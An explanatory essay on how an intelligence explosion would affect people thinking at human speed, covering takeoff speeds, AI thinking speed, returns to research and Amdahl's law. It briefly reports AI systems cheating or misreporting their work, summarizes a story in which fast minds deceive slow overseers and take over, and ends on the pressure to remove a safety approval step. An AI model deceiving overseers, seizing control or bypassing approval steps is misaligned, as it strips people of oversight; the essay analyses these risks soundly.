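# How an intelligence explosion would affect people who still live and think at ordinary human speed

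## What is an intelligence explosion, and who would not be accelerated?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress fit into months or less. The phrase dates from the 1960s and for decades appeared mainly in science fiction and speculative essays. By 2026 the leading AI companies were trying to automate their own research, and computer scientists, economists and some of those companies' staff were writing that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. Human brains would still run at their present speed during one. Unaccelerated people are humans whose own thinking stays at that speed, whatever tools they use, a group that currently includes everyone.

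### Good's argument and Vinge's wall

The statistician Irving John Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would be a better designer than the people who built it and could build a successor more intelligent than itself. If the successor did the same, Good wrote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

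The first round of improvement follows almost directly from the definitions. Later rounds depend on the further assumption that each gain in intelligence brings enough extra design skill to produce the next, which some people doubted. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought growing complexity might one day stall AI research. Computers would then end up about as smart as people, with quicker access to more knowledge. The argument also doesn't specify how long the improvements would take. They could take a weekend or two centuries, with very different effects on people's lives.

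Good was hopeful, and opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But he already saw that ultraintelligent machines, not people, would design all the later machines, and he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

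In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued from an analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems roughly as fast as natural selection does. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap between themselves and people as wide as the one between people and other animals. Vinge called this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

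Vinge's evidence that prediction would fail came partly from writers who had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully. This is evidence about what novelists can imagine, and it doesn't establish that forecasting must break down. Still, people could lose track of events simply because too much might happen in a week for anyone to read about it. Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

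### AI that does AI research

Good pictured a machine better than everyone at everything, but the modern version of the idea only needs AI systems that are good at AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research add to the effective research workforce. That larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. When AI systems design and build their own successors, and the successors do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

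The loop could involve hardware as well as software, but Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because its improvement cycle is shorter. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while better chips have to wait for factories that take years to build.

Feedback loops of this sort are common in technology and usually have little effect. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, worked through an example in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the improvement saves them about 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a difference too small to notice. If the product did 80% of the staff's work, the saving would be about 8%, and the next round would build on that gain. The strength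 of the feedback therefore depends heavily on how much of the work of improving the system is done by the system itself. Bostrom calls the point where the system does most of that work the "crossover".

Chan and colleagues also see that share as the difference between AI and earlier tools that helped to make better tools. They think a software-driven explosion is possible, on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, but that diminishing returns, scarce computing power and training runs that last months are among the things that could hold it back. They judged that the gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to start an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

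As of December 2026, AI systems do much of the work of developing AI, including most of the coding at the companies that build them. People still set the direction and step in when the systems cheat, misreport what they did or get stuck.

The economist Robin Hanson had a different objection, which Brundage also reports. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which depends on many separate parts. He therefore sees no single place to improve it and expects no one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. An automated research workforce partly answers this objection, because it could work on many parts at once. The objection still matters for people who are not accelerated, because if improvements come from everywhere, they would face a general speedup across many firms and countries rather than one laboratory pulling far ahead.

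### Faster, more numerous, or better

Writers often say that AI will "outpace" people without distinguishing the three advantages the word covers, which create rather different problems for the people left behind. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Grace's guide to an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, illustrates them with a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

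Thinking faster means completing the same chain of thought in less time. A software mind's speed factor is how many times faster than a human it thinks. The higher the factor, the more subjective time, meaning more thinking, the mind fits into each hour on the clock. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind with only this advantage.

More copies means many instances of one AI working in parallel, which adds labour without making any single chain of thought quicker. In Grace's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Copies do best on work that splits into pieces that can be solved and checked separately. They are also what AI companies could have most of. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level, at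 running costs like today's, a single leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Progress would speed up by much less than that ratio, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and some of the most valuable work is hard to divide.

Better thinking means solving problems that people could not solve however fast they thought or however many of them worked together. Vinge illustrated this by imagining a dog's mind running very fast and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Bostrom calls the three advantages speed, collective and quality superintelligence. He suspected that some problems have so many interlocking parts that nobody can solve them piece by piece or check the steps one at a time.

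If an AI system only thinks faster than humans, a person checking its work can follow each step but may run out of time. If there are a million copies of the system, the person can follow any one piece of work easily enough but has to check a sample because there is too much to review. If the system thinks better than humans, extra time may not help at all. Real systems could combine these three advantages, and Bostrom argued that a machine with any one of them could eventually build machines with the others.

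### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In Bostrom's definition, it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to modern information and tools, and ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He classified takeoffs by how long they last, considering what people could do in that time.

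A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough for people to deliberate. Governments could try several policies in turn, universities could train new kinds of expert, and people who were losing out could organise. Countries could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Earlier preparations would matter little, since people would develop better ideas during the takeoff.

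A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some chance to respond, but Bostrom thought they would have to rely on existing laws, agencies and security systems because building new ones takes too long. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can react within seconds, without the company as a whole considering the theft, because the company wrote the procedures and put the employee there months or years earlier. A society in a moderate takeoff would likewise depend on arrangements planned before it began. Bostrom also expected turbulence, with openings for small groups to gain unusual influence.

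A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which would leave people almost no time to act. They might not notice it until it was over. If it took days, someone might manage one simple step planned in advance, which Bostrom likened to opening the briefcase that holds nuclear launch codes.

Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable, while admitting that nothing in history resembles the alternatives. The reasoning rests on a simple relation:

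Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected effort to climb steeply once machines contributed to it, while recalcitrance stayed low. Grace rebuilt the argument in ten steps and did not think it held. Grace most doubted the step that infers a nearby crossover from a high rate of progress. Grace also checked whether more effort leads to faster progress, using renewable energy as a test case. Public funding jumped around 1980, but measures of technical progress barely responded. This test covers only one technology, and the money paid for human researchers, so it has limited bearing on a workforce that can copy itself.

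The definition that Chan and colleagues use, years of advances in months or less, best fits a moderate takeoff. But it describes the pace of progress, while Bostrom measured the time between two levels of ability. A period in which each month brought a year's progress could last six weeks or several years.

### The layers of unaccelerated people

Unaccelerated people would be in very different positions, even though they all think at about the same speed. The employees of AI companies who steer the fast systems are closest to events. They choose the goals, see internal results before anyone else and can stop a project. But they see less of the work each year, as the systems do more of it on their own. Chan and colleagues warn that as people withdraw from the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems.

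Most officials work outside the organisations that run the most advanced AI. They have legal powers that company staff lack, but much poorer information. Most of the data that would show an intelligence explosion beginning exists only inside AI companies, and the reporting rules of 2026 covered companies' internal use of AI poorly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that the resulting problems will need handling far faster than human institutions were built to act.

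Members of the public who have AI tools would still think at ordinary speed, even though they can produce in minutes what used to take days. Suppose an analyst needs five hours for a memo, four to draft it and one to check it and decide what to recommend. With a tool that drafts instantly, the analyst could produce five times as many memos, but each would still need an hour of judgement, which even faster drafting would not shorten. An analyst who skipped the checking could produce memos at the machine's pace but would no longer know what was in them. The same limit applies to a company employee reading a summary of what a thousand AI agents did overnight, and to an official with an AI adviser.

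Some people have no AI tools because they cannot afford them, cannot get them or don't want them. They think at the same speed as the analyst but have less help finding things out. They would learn of an intelligence explosion from other people's accounts and from its effects on their jobs, medical care and the security of the services they use.

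## How much faster than people could software minds think?

A mind's subjective time is clock time multiplied by its speed relative to a human's. A software mind running at 50 times human speed would do 50 hours of thinking in one hour, so a subjective week would take it about 3.4 hours.

| Speed factor | Clock time for one subjective week | Subjective time in one clock second | Subjective time in one clock day |
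|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.8 hours | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| 50 | 3.4 hours | 50 seconds | 50 days |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 seconds | 11.6 days | 2,700 years |
| 10,000,000 | 0.06 seconds | 116 days | 27,000 years |

Suppose a software mind asks someone a question, and the person answers eight hours later, after a night's sleep. If the mind runs at 50 times human speed, it has had almost 17 days to think. At 1,000 times human speed, roughly what Robin Hanson assumes for a typical brain emulation (a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain), it has had about 11 months.

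Software can also work without stopping. A full-time employee works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a mind running all week at human speed would work about four times as many hours. Comparisons between people and AI often count these extra hours as speed.

### Where the very large factors come from

Estimates that software minds could think millions of times faster than people come from comparing the parts of brains and computers. A human neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and most fire far less often, while the transistors in an ordinary processor switch billions of times a second. Bostrom compared 200 firings a second with two billion processor cycles, a ratio of ten million. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second.

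People who warn about AI sometimes illustrate this ratio with a slow-motion film of passengers on a station platform. The film is shot at 1,300 frames a second and played back at 50, so the passengers move 26 times slower than in life and look almost motionless. The argument is that software minds thinking ten million times faster than people would find them about as responsive as plants or rocks, and might give them about as much consideration.

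But one switch of a transistor accomplishes much less than one step of thought. The brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, whereas a chip does the equivalent work in many successive operations and spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Heat is a problem too. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a machine that matched its energy efficiency and ran ten million times faster would use 200 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station, for a single mind. A speedup of 100 times is much easier to defend, because chips could be 100,000 times worse than brains at dividing up the work and still be 100 times faster. A designer might also speed up only the urgent skills, by training a small, fast network to handle them while the full system thinks more slowly.

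Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) examines how fast physics would let computers run. The most basic limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram, one-litre computer this allows about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but the computer's matter would then resemble a black hole or a piece of the Big Bang. A computer made of ordinary matter has a much lower limit of about 10^15 changes a second, because above that rate the energy involved exceeds the energy of chemical bonds and the machine falls apart. Sandberg estimated that the computers of 2018 were about 100,000 times below that limit.

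The speed of light also limits the size of fast minds. A signal can travel at most 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, so a mind whose parts exchanged messages every femtosecond would have to be smaller than most bacteria. A computer that small could hold very little information, since Sandberg expects molecular storage to hold about one bit per atom. Long-distance communication would also feel slow to fast minds. A message sent through optical fibre takes nearly 0.2 seconds to reach the far side of the world and return. That would feel like about three minutes to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, and more than two days at a million times.

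### The speed explosion

Some writers have argued that software minds would reach these limits quickly by designing their own hardware. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was the first to set out the argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a shorter version in 1996. It starts from the observation that computers double in speed about every two years. Suppose that human-level AIs take over the design work and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one year on the clock, and the two after that take six months. The total is

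2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. For people watching, the first part would be undramatic. The AIs would be four times faster after three years and 16 times faster after three years and nine months. Over the next three months they would pass 1,000 times, with the tenth doubling taking about a day and a half.

Speed can't become infinite. The 100,000-fold gap that Sandberg describes leaves room for about 17 doublings. The argument also assumes that each doubling takes only two years of thought, but manufacturing the chips takes time too. If each generation needed six months of factory time that faster thinking couldn't shorten, 17 doublings would take about twelve and a half years instead of four. Later doublings might also need more thought than earlier ones.

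Another weakness is that better hardware need not mean faster thinking. Sandberg considers operations per second per dollar the most relevant trend, and even a pessimistic curve fitted to it implied a 95% chance of at least a further 100,000-fold improvement. But for the past two decades, much of the improvement in this measure has come from running more processors in parallel, while clock speeds have risen little. An AI developer can use the extra processors to run more copies of a model, or a larger model, instead of a faster one. Solomonoff expected AI with general human ability between 2022 and 2076, a more cautious window than the four-year sum might suggest.

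### How fast models are now

Language models produce text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports speeds of 45 to 49 tokens a second for OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra and 55 to 69 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. A person speaks at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. If speaking speed is a fair stand-in for the speed of human thought, these models think about 14 to 21 times as fast as people.

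Models run much faster on special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, about 225 times the rate of speech. Cerebras also runs Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second, nearly 300 times the rate of speech. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this is 23 times the speed of the median provider. Customers also pay extra for smaller speedups. OpenAI's *API Fast mode* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide lists the price as twice the standard rate.

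These figures measure how fast text comes out, which is a poor guide to how fast a model thinks. People do much of their thinking without words, and an experienced chess player may see a good move before they can say why. Models also differ in how many tokens they need. GPT-6 Astra produces tokens at almost the same speed on all five of its effort settings, but Artificial Analysis found that it took 3.1 minutes per test task on the lowest and 19.2 on the highest. The extra tokens raised its score on the firm's index from 43 to 57. Astra's token speed is no higher than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it took about 40 minutes per task in a test of operating a computer, against about 75 for Sol, and succeeded more often.

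Time per task is a better measure because it shows how long the work takes, and it makes models look much slower. In late November 2026, the highest-ranked model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 on its maximum setting, needed 41.5 minutes per task. Developers have used much of the available speed to let models think for longer. These times exclude time spent waiting for a program to run, because Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines them as the tokens a model writes divided by its writing speed.

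Calculating a speed factor from task times also requires knowing how long a person would take. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

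If the two to three days are eight-hour working days, the person would need 16 to 24 hours, and Claude was 8 to 12 times faster. If they are calendar days, the person would need 48 to 72 hours, and Claude was 24 to 36 times faster. The first ratio is closer to the difference in working speed, and the second is what a colleague waiting for the fix would notice. Both rest on one incident that the company chose to publish, and on its own guess at the human time.

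Comparing how long a person and an AI take on the same task doesn't work when the person might never finish. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Nobody knows how long a person would need to match that, so there is no human time to compare with the model's.

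### A thousand copies for an hour

Much of the speed that AI companies report comes from running copies in parallel. In one Anthropic experiment, a team of AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that would otherwise be lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A single agent would have needed more than a month to work 800 hours, so running agents in parallel saved a lot of time without making any of them think faster.

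Copies can speed up work on a problem only if some of its steps can be done at the same time. In Sandberg's example, one processor needs 999 steps to add 1,000 numbers, but with enough processors, separate machines can add pairs of numbers, then pairs of the results, and finish in ten rounds. Predicting the paths of three bodies that pull on each other by gravity can't be split up this way, because each position depends on the one before. The longest chain of steps that must happen in order is called the critical path, and extra processors can't shorten it. This is the reason for Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a task.

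Suppose a proof takes a person 100 hours of thought, with each idea building on the last. A single mind running at 1,000 times human speed would finish it in six minutes. A thousand copies of a mind running at human speed for an hour would do 1,000 hours of thinking in total, but they wouldn't finish the proof because no chain of thought among them would be longer than an hour.

Some jobs do split almost perfectly among many copies. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Doing four years of work in a month is 48 times faster, but different copies can fix different bugs, so this is little evidence of how fast any one copy works. Sandberg also warns against assuming that a problem must be solved one step at a time just because the obvious method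 works that way. Programmers often find a shortcut or an approximation that works on the cases people care about, even when the general problem is very hard.

### The view from the slow side

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Yudkowsky, humans are the fast thinkers. The stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and form a picture over a month and a half. The next picture comes ten years later. Humanity, which is much cleverer in the story than in reality, spends the decades between pictures working out the physics of the world they show. People eventually realise that they live in a simulation, and that the slow and not very bright beings running it are trying to teach them the word "rock".

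The aliens take another million human years to explain how to signal back. People use the time to study the aliens' psychology and to plan. When they can finally reply, they spend about 30 alien minutes talking their way onto the aliens' internet, then take over some computers and trick someone into mixing the contents of vials that arrive in the post. The mixture produces tiny machines, which build better ones. From first contact to the end, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, and the aliens never suspect anything.

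Fitting half a billion years into three days takes a speedup of about 60 billion times, some 6,000 times the ratio between transistor and neuron speeds. The humans are also smarter than the aliens, and there are a lot of them, so the story can't show the effect of speed alone. Its plot also needs a laboratory that makes proteins to order and a person who will mix whatever comes in the mail. The story does show how little the slow side sees. Each alien gesture is a single event to the aliens, but generations of human scholars have studied it.

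*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers software minds living in a fast virtual world. They might slow their communication with people to the highest rate a person could absorb. The paper predicts that even this would eventually stop making sense, because a brain's capacity has limits whatever equipment someone connects to it. People outside the virtual world would see thinking speed up until they could no longer follow it, and would never witness the intelligence explosion itself. Current models are far from this. They compute nothing between requests, so no subjective time passes for them when a person takes a week to reply.

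### Waiting for the physical world

The usual objection to arguments from speed is that a fast mind still has to wait for slow things. For example, a military drone might need a person's approval before each shot. An AI that took over the decision would remove that delay, but the drone would still have to fly to the target, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten the flight to match. Flying 100 times faster would take about 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and the drone would break up long before reaching that speed.

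Sandberg describes the same difficulty for sensing and acting. A camera that takes more pictures each second collects less light for each one. A mind at 1,000 times human speed that wanted 30 pictures per subjective second would need 30,000 per second of real time, each with a thousandth of the light. At high enough speeds, so few photons reach each picture that random variation obscures the image, and Sandberg writes that to fast sensors "the world is dim and noisy".

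Motors and other moving parts are slow as well. A command has to travel to the part and a report has to travel back, and in many machines larger parts take longer to respond. If a robot arm takes one second to lift a cup, a mind at 1,000 times human speed waits the equivalent of about 17 minutes, and one at a million times human speed waits about 11.6 days. Small, nearby machines respond soonest. The humans in Yudkowsky's story also have to wait, most of them in frozen sleep, until they have tiny machines in the aliens' world.

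Waiting is less of a handicap than the drone example suggests. Quick decisions can be very valuable even during a physical process that nobody can speed up. An airbag's electronics decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 thousandths of a second of the start of a crash, and Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. Sandberg notes that computers became useful for these tasks once they passed a certain speed. A fast mind could also do other things while it waited. At 1,000 times human speed, it could hold hundreds of phone conversations at once, give each caller full attention, and check every sentence before speaking. It could hire people to do physical work. A rival who thought at ordinary speed would need a year to do as much thinking as the fast mind did in about nine hours.

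The size of the advantage therefore depends on how much of a job is physical. Writing software or proving theorems involves almost no waiting for the outside world, while growing cells or building a power station is mostly waiting. AI research is in between. OpenAI says its researchers often started a batch of experiments at night and looked at the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. The model gathers and summarises the results much faster, but each experiment still takes time to run, and a person has to read the summary before choosing the next one.

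## How fast would the world itself change?

Thinking speed, the pace of AI progress and the pace of change in the world are separate quantities. The pace of AI progress is how quickly new systems become more capable or cheaper to run, and the pace of change in the world is how quickly people's jobs, medicines, weapons and laws change. OpenAI's researchers may fit several rounds of experiments into a day, but their models won't necessarily improve several times faster, and a better model changes nothing in a hospital until the staff start using it.

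AI can become more capable without working faster, and faster research does not always make the world change faster. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor without writing text any faster. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must give 15 days' public notice, as Forethought notes. Designing the vaccine faster would not have shortened that delay.

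### How quickly the software improves itself

Software efficiency is the amount of work a company gets out of a given stock of chips. If AI systems do all the research and the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But further improvements take more effort to find, because the easy ones have gone. Progress speeds up or fades depending on which effect is stronger.

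The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance. r is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research input doubles, where the total covers all the research done so far. In other words, efficiency grows in proportion to total research raised to the power r. Doubling efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much total research, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as many researchers now share the work, so the time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

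2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 79% of the time. Measured in units of the first doubling, the total is

1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.50 + ... ≈ 4.85

and infinitely many doublings fit into it, as in Solomonoff's argument about computer speeds. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 19% longer than the last. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing.

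The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for today's gains from software alone.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 72% | 7 days | 15 months |
| 1.5 | 79% | 17 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 7 weeks | 28 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 4.5 months | 45 months |
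| 0.8 | 119% | 21 months | 9 years |

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean accelerating progress in all three. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values at which progress would fade.

To turn these estimates into a forecast, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

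dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much it helps to add researchers working in parallel, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and r is λ divided by β. The historical estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which would make each doubling of software quality take 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings would take about 17 months. AI would then be improving more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

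The formula behind the table assumes that λ is 1. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17. This half-year delay doesn't change the general conclusion.

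Other problems could matter more. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers. Their data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying chips, and some software improvements only help when there are more chips, so r could be lower when the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, and including them could raise r. Economists have tested equations like this one against growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the equations hold when research labour grows a thousandfold.

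### What could hold the loop back

Chan and colleagues name four frictions. One of them, diminishing returns, is already included in the value of r. The five-week figure assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that the other three frictions have no effect.

Shortages of computing power and data could slow AI progress. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full size, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones and might get better at it with more research. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. Models that do mathematics and coding increasingly learn from their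 own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. In biology, checking an answer often requires a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

AI systems may also be unable to do some research tasks, leaving people to do them at ordinary speed. Nobody has good data on which tasks these are. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work, covering both hardware and software, which found that growth could still explode if automation spread to the remaining tasks quickly enough.

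Some steps also take a long time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by making training more efficient, or avoid it by improving the same model repeatedly, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain fed back into research at once. Real feedback comes in rounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines how this changes the result, and calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares the process to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Rounds of AI research can last months or years.

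Ord proves that capability can grow to infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions both hold. The rounds of improvement must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. Infinitely many rounds fit if each takes half as long as the one before, but not if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, because that sum grows without limit. They also don't fit if rounds have a minimum length, however large the gain from each.

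He thinks a minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines would take decades. The quickest of these improvement loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon.

This makes a true runaway harder to reach than the economists' equations imply, but still allows dramatic acceleration. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds improve AI twofold, fourfold, then sixteenfold. The improvement never becomes infinite, but after nine months AI is 128 times better. At the end of Chan and colleagues' 17 months, software efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks. To keep up that pace, a three-month training run would have to deliver six doublings, a 64-fold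 gain, unless companies got most of their gains from improving existing models. People outside the companies might then see about as many new systems a year as before, each much further ahead of the last. Ord warns that larger jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at the steady rate human researchers can sustain, then speed up as AI takes over more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off as it meets the limits of the chips, the algorithms or the data.

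It would be hard to tell which phase the world was in, because tiny differences near the borderline decide whether growth runs away, and measurements of AI ability are rough. But people could be in trouble even without runaway growth. If AI research ran ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would still make as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

### A century of technology in a decade

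Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extended the argument from AI to technology in general. They conclude that once AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not happen within ten years. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps within a few years.

The estimate starts from growth rates in 2025. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient each year. Together these made training more than ten times as effective every year. The number of chips available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. If companies used all the gains from training to run AI workers on less computing power, the effective number of AI researchers would grow about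 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade means making technology advance ten times as fast, which would take about 21.5 times as much research effort because researchers duplicate each other's work. New ideas would also become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade, to hold that pace. By the end of the decade, research effort would need to be roughly 600 times its original level.

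In Forethought's conservative scenario, companies can't make their training runs any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own development, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. To allow for laboratory equipment and slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the growth in that scenario.

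The margin looks enormous, but it depends on the assumption that adding more thinkers keeps helping. The world's research effort grew only about 20-fold over the past century, so the equation is being applied far beyond the evidence for it. In a footnote, Forethought's paper uses a different equation, in which extra researchers do the easily divided tasks first and then have to wait for experiments. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes technology grow about 20% a year, while fitting a century of progress into a decade requires about 15%. That equation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and according to the footnote, the case "no longer seems clear" once this difficulty is included.

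The estimate is also an average across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a century's progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, as long as mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. Someone living through such a decade could see astonishing new software and still wait just as long for a hip replacement.

They expect physical change to follow once robots can do most manual work and build more robots. In 2025 the best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 and, outside specialised tasks, were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. If a better robot at the same price could replace a worker paid $50,000 a year and work five times the hours, it would earn $250,000 a year. It would cost perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it would pay for itself in under six months. If the owners spent all the earnings on more robots,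 the number of robots could double about twice a year. Factories would take longer. If automated factories took two years to build copies of themselves, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any one time, their number would double about every two and a half years. Both estimates assume robots with human skill, which is the hardest part to achieve. Even an optimistic industrial boom would run far slower than software, where the later doublings in the table take weeks.

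### Slow steps and the pressure to remove them

Amdahl's law applies beyond computing, to any job with steps that happen one after another. If a share p of the job runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a job runs 1,000 times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job runs about 9.9 times faster. Running the 90% a million times faster raises that only to about 10, because the remaining 10% limits the pace however clever or fast the machines become.

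The same arithmetic gives people a strong reason to get rid of the remaining 10%. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are design and testing and 10 are spent waiting for a safety officer's approval. If AI makes the design and testing 1,000 times faster, they take about two hours, and the project lasts about ten days, almost all of it spent waiting. Removing the approval, which would once have saved a tenth of the time, would now cut the project from ten days to two hours, even though the officer works as fast as before.

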